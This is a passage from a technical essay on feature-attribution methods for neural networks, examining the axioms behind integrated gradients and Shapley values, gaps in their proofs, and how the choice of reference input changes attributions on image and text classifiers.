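g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g are equal because both return zero when x₁ is below 1 and reduce to the same expression otherwise. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), their output rises from 0 to 1. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of 0.5 and scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, that input rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions.

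This is a problem for a developer who wants to know how a classifier responds to its inputs, because training could produce either network by chance. It matters less to someone studying the internal workings of one network.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | no | yes | only in special cases | yes | yes |
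| Occlusion | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LIME, all masks, no feature selection | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entries for DeepLIFT assume a network without products such as attention. DeepLIFT fails symmetry because a network can compute a symmetric function while processing the symmetric inputs differently. LIME, as usually run with random masks and a lasso, satisfies linearity and symmetry only approximately. Sources disagree about whether LIME satisfies sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues say this is not guaranteed, because the neighbourhood LIME samples may lie entirely in a flat region. Sarpong and Commey list LIME as sensitive. That is correct when the masks remove whole words or super-pixels, because removal takes the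 input all the way to the reference value.

### From the axioms to a straight line

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy every axiom on the list, so choosing between them takes a further argument. Sundararajan and colleagues build theirs on path methods. A path method moves from x′ to x along some route γ and credits each feature with the change in output that occurs as that feature moves:

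φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

For min(x₁, x₂), one route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises x₁ first and then x₂. The output stays at 0 while x₁ moves and rises to 1 while x₂ moves, so the scores are (0, 1). The opposite order gives (1, 0), and so does the straight line that integrated gradients uses. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5). Every route satisfies completeness, because the sum of the scores depends only on the endpoints.

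Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They took this from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about cost sharing, the problem of dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. On any other path, one feature is further along than another at some point, and they constructed a symmetric function for which two such features get unequal scores.

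"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, as Shapley values do. Its objections to Shapley values are mainly practical. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The orderings also pass through mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

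### Two gaps in the proof

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Friedman's theorem comes from cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must allow negative scores, which allows paths that the theorem excluded.

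The product x₁x₂ shows the problem. Suppose the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) first goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output within the square.

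To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never move a feature back towards the reference. These include Shapley values. They left open whether the original axioms at least limit the choice to path methods of some kind, including those whose paths do move features back.

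The argument from symmetry also has a gap, which Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Symmetry applies only to features that start at the same value and end at the same value. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ and x₂ end at different values, so the axiom does not constrain the path. A method can follow the straight line where symmetry applies and take a different path elsewhere.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Dividing x₂ by 3 makes both features run from 0 to 1, so symmetry applies. Among methods that follow a single path along which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and the unit requirement.

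Their other characterisations use different axioms, and one starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ at (2, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), Shapley values give each feature half the output because the product is zero if either feature is zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output because x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. If a method must split every such product in this way and also meet a continuity condition, integrated gradients is the only candidate for smooth functions.

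The choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values depends partly on whether one finds that split fairer or thinks indispensable features deserve equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, and they expect that other properties, suited to other settings, would rule out integrated gradients. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticises the standard axioms on different grounds, arguing that the methods that satisfy them tend to produce similar attributions.

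### How the reference moves the credit

All these results take the reference input x′ as given. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any x′. Sensitivity and symmetry are defined relative to whichever x′ the user supplies, and linearity, dummy and implementation invariance put no condition on it. A method can therefore satisfy every axiom whether the reference is a black image, a white image or an unrelated photograph.

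The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice can change which feature gets the credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₂ instead of x₁.

References in between give every split in between. For a reference of (r, 0), with r from 0 to 1, x₂ is the smaller number over the first r/(2 + r) of the path, and the scores are

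φ₁ = 2(1 − r)/(2 + r) and φ₂ = 3r/(2 + r)

The two attributions are equal at r = 0.4, and x₂ ranks first for larger r. They add up to 1 for every r, and the output at each of these references is 0. So neither the axioms nor a rule that the reference output should be near zero can determine which feature ranks first.

### What a reference is for

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to be a neutral input, with an output near zero and no signal. The near-zero output is convenient because the scores then add up to roughly f(x), and a reader can ignore the baseline when interpreting them. But the example above shows that this condition doesn't determine the scores, so the choice of baseline depends on "no signal", which has no formal definition. They say that an image of pure noise qualifies as well as a black one, and the advantage they mention for black is that it may give cleaner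 pictures of edges, which would make the attributions look more plausible without showing that they are more faithful to the model.

For some models, the near-zero condition is also hard to meet. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) gives the example of DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs a class score and box coordinates for each. DETR still produces boxes and class scores when given a completely black image, and it is hard to work backwards from all-zero coordinates to an image that would produce them.

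Using a distribution of references avoids relying on one special input. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the axioms to this case. Completeness, for example, then requires the scores to add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. For min(x₁, x₂), weighting (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally gives each feature a score of 0.5.

A patient whose blood sugar is exactly average always scores zero on that feature against an average reference. Averaging the scores from comparisons with a whole population of patients can help. If risk rises as blood sugar moves away from the average in either direction, this patient gets a negative score, which correctly reflects a lower risk than most. If risk rises in a straight line with blood sugar, the positive and negative comparisons cancel and the score is still zero.

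The user still has to choose the distribution, and the choice is harder when features are correlated. Suppose a classifier outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, and are 1 or −1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are (1, 0) if one fills in missing features independently of the ones present. If one instead fills them in with values that fit the ones present, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because x₂ reveals x₁. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for nearly all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it runs the model on combinations that never occur. For a developer looking for header words, the independent version seems better, because the other can give credit to a word that the classifier ignores.

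Cui and Fan take a third position, that the reference can be any input the user wants to compare with. The scores then explain only the difference between two outputs by the difference between two inputs. On this view, neither answer for min(x₁, x₂) needs defending. The reference (1, 0) is for someone who wants to know how raising x₂ from 0 to 3 changed the output when x₁ was already 1. A developer who suspects that the header of a newsgroup post affects its classification can use the same post without its header as the reference.

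This position is the easiest of the three to defend because it goes no further than the axioms guarantee, but it gives little guidance to a user who has no particular comparison in mind. Cui and Fan themselves fall back on an all-black image, arguing that pixel values start from zero for both people and models. That doesn't hold for a network whose inputs run from −1 to 1, where zero is mid-grey.

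They also propose judging a method by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′). This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't rank different ways of dividing the same total among the features. For min(x₁, x₂), the scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have an error of zero.

### What a score implies about nearby inputs

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large group of methods. In their setting, a user sees the attribution for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about what the output does as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. One hypothesis might be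 that the output rises and the other that it falls. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Here "linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately large ReLU networks are.
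- The reference lies outside the range being asked about or, if it is a distribution, has some probability outside it.

For any rule that decides between two hypotheses from the attribution alone, let p₀ be its chance of being right on the worst-case model for one hypothesis, and p₁ its chance on the worst-case model for the other. Then p₀ + p₁ is at most 1, which is the total a coin toss gives.

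Even with one feature, an attribution score that satisfies completeness does not determine whether the model's output is rising or falling at the input. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each, but at x = 1 the output of A is rising and that of B is falling. A third model, |2x − 1|, outputs 1 at both points and so gets a score of zero, although its output is rising steeply at x = 1. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it elsewhere to give the score any value they choose.

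They apply this to telling a loan applicant whether to raise or lower some quantity, and to checking whether a model responds to small changes in a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, can reliably detect such a response if the changes are small enough.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable reference distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the true slope more than a quarter of the time. They also tested neural networks trained on real data and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every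 method was close to chance on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they don't show how well scores for larger patches would do.

One reply is that the scores were never meant to describe small changes. Model B's score of 1 correctly describes the change from 0 to 1, so it doesn't mislead a user who wants to know about that change. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, where most methods give the right answer, or features with only two values, such as the presence or absence of a word. The developer with the newsgroup classifier is asking about a two-valued feature.

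This reply holds only partly, because with several features, a feature's score needn't match the effect of removing it. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₂ a score of zero, yet setting x₂ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs to find out. This is easy for a handful of suspicious header words, but it is less help to a developer who doesn't yet know which words to suspect.

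Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy all of a small set of intuitive properties. That description is looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result closer to Sarpong and Commey's description, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information.

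### Five hidden choices and a checklist

Because the axioms leave so much to the user, Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers state their choices. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, which papers often leave implicit.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP, KernelSHAP |
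| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
| Path | By what route from reference to input? | Integrated gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the backward pass preserve? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

In their view, it is no fault in a method that its scores depend on the reference. The fault lies with researchers who don't state the reference, or who present the result as the one true attribution. Their checklist asks a study to report ten things:

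1. the model and the output it explains, such as a logit or a probability;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the reference input or distribution;
4. the value function or perturbation distribution;
5. the path or sampling scheme;
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't;
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty;
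8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that could affect this use.

The third item would have exposed the difference between the two answers for min(x₁, x₂). The ninth is too lenient. It calls for a measure of faithfulness, with deletion and insertion scores among the suggestions, but doesn't explicitly require a study to report what the test put in place of the removed features. Sarpong and Commey note elsewhere that these scores depend on that replacement value, so a study could complete all ten items and still omit a choice that affects which method scores best.

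## Changing the reference input on image classifiers

Users of integrated gradients conventionally use a black image as the baseline for a photograph, though the method's axioms don't favour it over any other. The results can look odd. In one example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Inception V4 correctly recognises a killer whale, but the attribution assigns no importance to the black parts of the whale.

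### Why black pixels score zero

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel compared with a black reference scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. Dropping the factor would avoid this, but the scores would no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Consider a toy whale detector with two pixels, A on the whale's black back and B on its white eye patch. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the logit is

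f(A, B) = (1 − A) + B

The detector relies equally on A being dark and B being bright. For the whale, A = 0 and B = 1, so the logit is 2. A black reference (A = B = 0) has a logit of 1, and integrated gradients attributes the increase from 1 to 2 entirely to B, which gets a score of 1 while A gets 0. A white reference (A = B = 1) also has a logit of 1, but with it A gets the score of 1 and B gets 0.

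Pixels that are dark but not black also lose credit. If two pixels have the same average gradient and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, a black reference gives the brighter one nine times as much credit. In colour photographs, this happens separately in each channel. A pure red pixel gets credit only for its red value, because its green and blue values are zero, the same as in the reference.

Sturmfels and colleagues note that this behaviour follows from the purpose of a reference, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit.

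The display can also hide dark pixels. In *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez criticise multiplying the scores by the original photograph before showing them. This keeps every dark pixel dark whatever its score, so the whale's back would stay dark even with a better reference.

### Other reference images

Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of that colour. A mid-grey baseline splits the credit evenly between A and B in the toy detector, but it would give no credit to a mid-grey pixel on an elephant.

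Another possible reference is the valid image furthest from the photograph, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Its values are black wherever the photograph's are above the midpoint and white wherever they are below. Every value in the photograph then differs from its reference by at least half the brightness range, so none is ignored for matching the reference. However, this image is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, and the whale's outline is still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image contains too much information to represent missing information.

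A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes texture and sharp edges but keeps the broad areas of colour. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they get little credit, and the attribution favours edges and fine texture. In the middle of the whale's back, the average of many black pixels is still black, so the score there is zero, as it is with a black reference.

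A uniform noise baseline sets every value at random between black and white, so it has no shapes and no dominant colour. But some of its values will happen to be close to those in the photograph, and the pixels where this happens, which vary each time the noise is sampled, get almost no attribution.

| Reference | A | B | Logit | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
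| White | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most distant image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred copy, with A and B deep inside their patches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, one possible draw | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

"Gaussian noise" can mean two different references. Sturmfels and colleagues add bell-curve noise to the photograph itself, so a small amount gives a grainy copy of the whale. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, ignore the photograph and centre the noise on mid-grey. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), they draw each value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and move anything outside the range to the nearest end. About 16% of the values land on exactly −1, so in a black area a single draw still matches, and therefore hides, roughly one in six values.

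### Averaging over many references

The luck of the draw matters less if one averages the scores over many references, as expected gradients does:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here E is the average over references x′ drawn from a chosen distribution D and over values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the toy detector, using uniform noise for the references gives A and B an average score of 0.5 each. The sum of the scores converges more slowly than with a single reference, because the same number of samples has to cover both the path and the distribution.

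The user now has to choose D. One option is the training images, on the reasoning that the best guess about an unknown pixel is what photographs usually contain. Each reference is then the kind of image the network has learned from, although a half-and-half blend of the input and a reference is not. Some references may also show the same class as the input. This is rare with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with two equally common classes it would happen half the time, and comparing the input with an image of its own class gives little information about what separates the classes.

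Centring Gaussian noise on the photograph makes expected gradients resemble SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. If x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise, the formula becomes

φᵢ = E[ −εᵢ × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ ]

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input is

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ ]

Sturmfels and colleagues print the first formula without its minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every score. SmoothGrad always measures the gradient at the full amount of noise, while expected gradients measures it at every amount from none to full. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise makes neighbouring pixels less alike, so the network can't rely on one pixel from a group of similar ones.

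The different multipliers have a larger effect than this resemblance suggests. For a linear model with weight wᵢ on pixel i, SmoothGrad gives wᵢxᵢ, the same as gradient × input. Expected gradients gives every pixel zero because the noise averages out (apart from any clipping at black and white). The noisy copies therefore have the same average output as the photograph, so there is no difference to attribute to the pixels.

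Payne and colleagues average the gradient over points within a set distance of the photograph, so they choose a distance instead of a reference. On a ResNet-34, distances of 1, 500 and 2,000 gave visibly different maps. Their formula leaves out the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels can get credit, but the scores no longer add up to a change in the output.

### An early comparison with no winner

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these references on Inception V4, using 1,000 photographs the network had classified correctly. For each reference, they ranked the pixels by score, replaced the highest-ranked ones, and recorded how much of the original logit remained. A steeper fall in the logit suggests that the network depends more on the highest-ranked pixels. They replaced pixels with the average colour in one test and with blurred pixels in another, and included a random ranking as a control.

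Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, an early sign that a method can score better when the replacement value matches its reference. Another version of the test replaced a box around the centre of mass of each attribution. All the references scored about the same on it, and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

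They declined to name a best reference. They had chosen the strength of the blur and of the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily, and had used 500 samples for every reference, although a constant colour needs fewer. They also asked whether uniform noise would have done even better if the test had replaced pixels with uniform noise.

### Separating the reference from the path

Many later papers changed the path instead of the reference. A photograph at 10% brightness is an unusual input, and the network's gradients there may be unreliable. Some researchers therefore used generative models, which produce realistic images from random noise. Running such a model backwards turns a photograph into noise through a series of intermediate images, which form a curved path. These methods scored better than integrated gradients with a black reference, and their developers credited the more natural path.

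Kavak and Wachinger point out that these methods change two things at once, because they also replace the black reference with noise. To separate the two changes, they write any path as a straight line plus a detour:

γ(t) = (1 − t)x′ + t x + ξ(t)

The detour ξ(t) is zero at both ends. Choosing x′ sets the reference, and choosing ξ sets the path.

| Method | Reference | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | one fixed image, usually black | straight |
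| Expected gradients | training images | straight |
| Guided integrated gradients | one fixed image, usually black | moves pixels with small gradients first |
| Blur integrated gradients | heavily blurred copy | gradual sharpening |
| Flow-based methods | noise computed from the photograph | the generative model's curve |
| Expected Gaussian integrated gradients | random noise centred on mid-grey | straight |

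The total of the scores depends only on the two endpoints, so changing the path can't change it. If a new path raises one pixel's score, the other scores combined must fall by the same amount. But changing the reference can change f(x′) and therefore the total. In the toy detector, the total is 1 with a black reference and 2 with the most distant image as the reference.

The path can still change how the total is split among the pixels, but only if they interact. In the toy detector each pixel acts independently, so every path from the same reference gives the same two scores. Image networks have many interactions like the one in min(x₁, x₂). Curved paths could still help there even though the total is fixed, because a different split can change which pixel ranks first.

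Some new paths still give the killer whale's black pixels a score of zero. In guided integrated gradients, every pixel moves only towards its final value, so a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image never changes. To get a nonzero score, such a pixel has to brighten and then darken again along the path.

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution to another at the least cost, has been used to argue for curved paths. The flow-based method OTFlowSHAP tries to follow the optimal path from the distribution of noise to the distribution of images. But Kavak and Wachinger use an established result to show that when the cost is the squared distance, the optimal path between each noise image and its matching photograph is a straight line. With that cost, a perfect version of OTFlowSHAP would be ordinary integrated gradients with an unusual reference, and any curve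 would come from the approximation.

They also find problems in two published diffusion-based methods. DDPath's printed algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the steps along the path. For f(x) = x and a move from 0 to 0.5, it gives a score of 1 instead of 0.5. DiffIG steers its paths with a model trained on nearly the same insertion-minus-deletion measure used to test it. But DiffIG's own results show that it keeps 96–99% of its best score without steering, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging several random paths.

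### The reference accounts for most of the gain

Kavak and Wachinger tested 15 attribution methods on correctly classified images from three datasets: 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs, and 1,020 of flowers. They paired each dataset with two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, for six combinations. They used nine measures to assess faithfulness, whether the attribution scores fall on the object, and whether the map changes with the class it explains.

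Two of the measures are the deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as the test removes the highest-scoring pixels, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as the test adds those pixels to an emptied image, so higher is better. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
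|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Curved path from a diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Curved path from a flow model, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line, one Gaussian reference | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Straight lines, 16 Gaussian references averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 |

A single random noise image, which needs no generative model, did slightly better on both scores than either curved path. It also had a lower deletion score than black in all six combinations, though the gap varied. With 16 references, the deletion score fell from 0.557 to 0.164 for the transformer on cats and dogs, but only from 0.092 to 0.051 for ResNet-50 on flowers.

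Kavak and Wachinger tested what the generative models contribute by removing their parts one at a time. They first kept each model's noise image as the reference but replaced the curved path with a straight one. Changing the black reference to noise in this way improved the deletion score from 0.264 to 0.137 for both models. Adding the curve changed the score to 0.136 for PixelDiT and worsened it to 0.156 for the diffusion model.

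Next they shuffled the references, so that each photograph's path began at a noise image computed from a different photograph. The deletion score improved in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and generative model, to averages of about 0.125 and 0.127. If the pairing of each photograph with its own noise image held useful information, the scores should have got worse.

The case against curved paths is stronger for the diffusion model than for PixelDiT. For the diffusion model, 33 of 48 statistical comparisons across the nine measures favoured the straight line and 3 favoured the curve. For PixelDiT, 10 favoured the straight line, 13 favoured the curve, and 25 showed no clear difference. The curve did better in all six combinations on a measure of whether groups of pixels with higher scores also have larger effects on the output. The results support Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that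 curved paths bring no consistent gain, but they don't show that PixelDiT's curve is useless.

Averaging 16 Gaussian references ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. It also took 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single reference, so Kavak and Wachinger compared it with averaging 16 random paths from one Gaussian reference, which takes the same number. The random paths gave a deletion score of 0.099, compared with 0.090 for the 16 references. About three quarters of the improvement over a single straight line therefore did not require more references, and may come simply from averaging out noisy gradients. The extra references mattered far more on another measure, the correlation between the scores of random groups of pixels and the effect of replacing them, which was 0.207 with 16 references and 0.078 with 16 paths.

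The extra computation also complicates the comparison between Gaussian noise and training images. Expected gradients had a nominal budget of 100 gradient calculations, while the 16 Gaussian references used about 1,600. With one Gaussian reference, the budgets are similar, and noise scores better on deletion but worse on insertion than training images.

A larger limitation is that every removal test in the study replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour. Kavak and Wachinger chose this colour so that it would differ from the black reference, but it is close to the centre of the Gaussian reference. On their scale from −1 to 1, the ImageNet average is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, and the Gaussian noise is centred on 0. The tests therefore measure what happens when pixels turn roughly mid-grey. Scores computed against black describe what happens when pixels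 turn black, and may describe it correctly.

The gradient × input result may reflect the same effect. The method's built-in reference is zero, which is mid-grey on this scale. Its deletion score of 0.199 is better than the 0.264 of integrated gradients with a black reference, even though it uses only one gradient and can fail when the output saturates. Repeating the tests with black as the replacement value would show how much of the Gaussian reference's lead depends on the match. This problem affects the comparison between straight and curved paths less, because both start from the same noise image.

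One test that needs no replacement value checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a human outline of the object. It did in 71% of photographs with a black reference, 81% with one Gaussian reference and 85% with 16 Gaussian references. But a method can agree with the outline without measuring how pixels affect the classifier. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation reached 84%, although its scores had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing pixels.

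### When a new reference reorders the methods

A method may outperform integrated gradients because the comparison uses a black reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to check this. Its method changes only the path from the reference to the photograph. It splits the difference between the two images into layers with singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a table of numbers. The path starts with the layers that account for most of the difference, so broad shapes tend to appear before fine detail.

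In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues start integrated gradients and its guided and spectral versions from a black image, which they call the zero reference. In an appendix, they also tried the average colour and a blurred copy of the image as references, using a ResNet-18 network and 500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

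| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The three methods rank differently in every column. With the zero reference, the spectral method scores more than twice as high as integrated gradients, a gap of 0.189. With the average colour, the guided method comes first. With the blurred copy, integrated gradients overtakes the guided method and comes within about 0.01 of the spectral method. Changing the reference for integrated gradients raises its score by 0.147, which is most of its gap with the zero reference.

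Kim and colleagues conclude instead that their method is robust, because its score varies by only 0.032 across the three references. This is an advantage for a user who doesn't know which reference to choose. The spectral path may explain the small variation. A partial sum of the layers is usually not zero at a pixel where the full difference is zero, so a black pixel can brighten partway along the path, return to black and receive attribution on the way. The path could therefore offset some of the harm done by a black reference, and would help less when the reference is better.

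Blur integrated gradients changes both the reference and the path, but results in the same appendix suggest that the reference alone accounts for nearly all of its lead over integrated gradients with a black reference. In the main ImageNet experiment with ResNet-18, the two methods scored 0.312 and 0.159, respectively. In the appendix, integrated gradients scored 0.304 with a blurred reference and its usual straight path. The two experiments may differ in their images and in the strength of the blur.

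### References for a particular question

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" by the network's output rather than the image's appearance. The target is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the photograph and changes its pixels in small steps until the prediction approaches this target, then uses the resulting image as the reference. For ImageNet, an exact match would give every class a probability of 0.001, which would meet the condition that the output should be near zero.

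However, the reference may still carry a signal. Changes too small for people to see can alter a network's prediction, so an image may still look like a whale when the prediction is undecided. Partly for this reason, Martino and Tschiatschek add penalties that favour smooth changes. The process may also stop before the prediction reaches the target, in which case the scores account for the difference from the prediction at that point. On ResNet-18, the method had an insertion score of 0.492, compared with 0.415 for integrated gradients and 0.563 for blur integrated gradients. The test used blurred pixels, which Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge may have favoured the blur method.

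In medicine, a reference with a clear signal can be more useful than an empty one. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers for very large microscope images of tissue. The software cuts each slide into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines the vectors into one prediction. A vector of zeros, used as a reference, may represent something unintended. The average vector leans towards the most common class, and randomly chosen patches may come from the same class as the slide.

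Vu and colleagues take their reference from the opposite class. To explain why the classifier labelled a slide as containing a tumour, they compare the slide with patches from tumour-free slides. This breaks the rule that a reference should carry no signal, but it suits a pathologist, who is likely to ask what sets the slide apart from healthy tissue. The choice is also close to Cui and Fan's view that a reference can be any input the user wants to compare with.

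Their experiments don't show that this reference works better than the others. Every method based on integrated gradients used the same opposite-class reference, so the main results contain no comparison between references. The test also starts with opposite-class patches and replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest scores first, so its starting point matches the reference.

On breast-cancer slides with one of the two classifiers, integrated gradients scored 0.891 on the accuracy version of this test, the plain gradient, which has no reference, scored 0.893, and the new method scored 0.950. But the new method also explains a different quantity, the squared distance between the classifier's logits for the slide and for the reference, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of reference.

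An opposite class is also harder to choose when there are more than two classes. One of the datasets contains three types of kidney cancer. Comparing one type with the second may highlight different tissue than comparing it with the third, and a reference that mixes the second and third does not show these differences separately.

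## Changing the reference input on sentiment classifiers

A black image represents missing pixels poorly, but it is still an image. The usual reference inputs for text either do not correspond to any text or correspond to text that nobody would write, such as a hundred padding tokens in a row. Each has a known weakness, and switching between them on sentiment classifiers has reversed the ranking of published attribution methods.

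### Points between words

A text model takes a review as a grid with one embedding per row. The reference is another grid of the same size, usually with the same embedding in every row. Users often keep the text's start and end markers in the reference, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for their translation model, so those markers score zero.

Integrated gradients moves each token's embedding in a straight line from the reference to its actual value. If embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 3) and the reference at (0, 0), the halfway point would be (0.5, 1.5), which probably isn't any word's embedding. In an image, by contrast, a pixel halfway between black and white is an ordinary grey pixel. A text model normally sees only the embeddings of actual tokens in training, so its gradients between them may be unreliable.

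The reference also determines which words look neutral. A simple model might add a fixed number of points for each token, with 3 for "great", 0 for "movie" and −2 for "dull". If the reference token is worth 0, the attribution scores equal those points. If it is worth 1, the scores become 2, −1 and −3, and "movie" seems to count against the film. The order stays the same because every score drops by 1. In a real network, the words interact and the gradients depend on where the path starts, so the order can change too.

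### Five candidates

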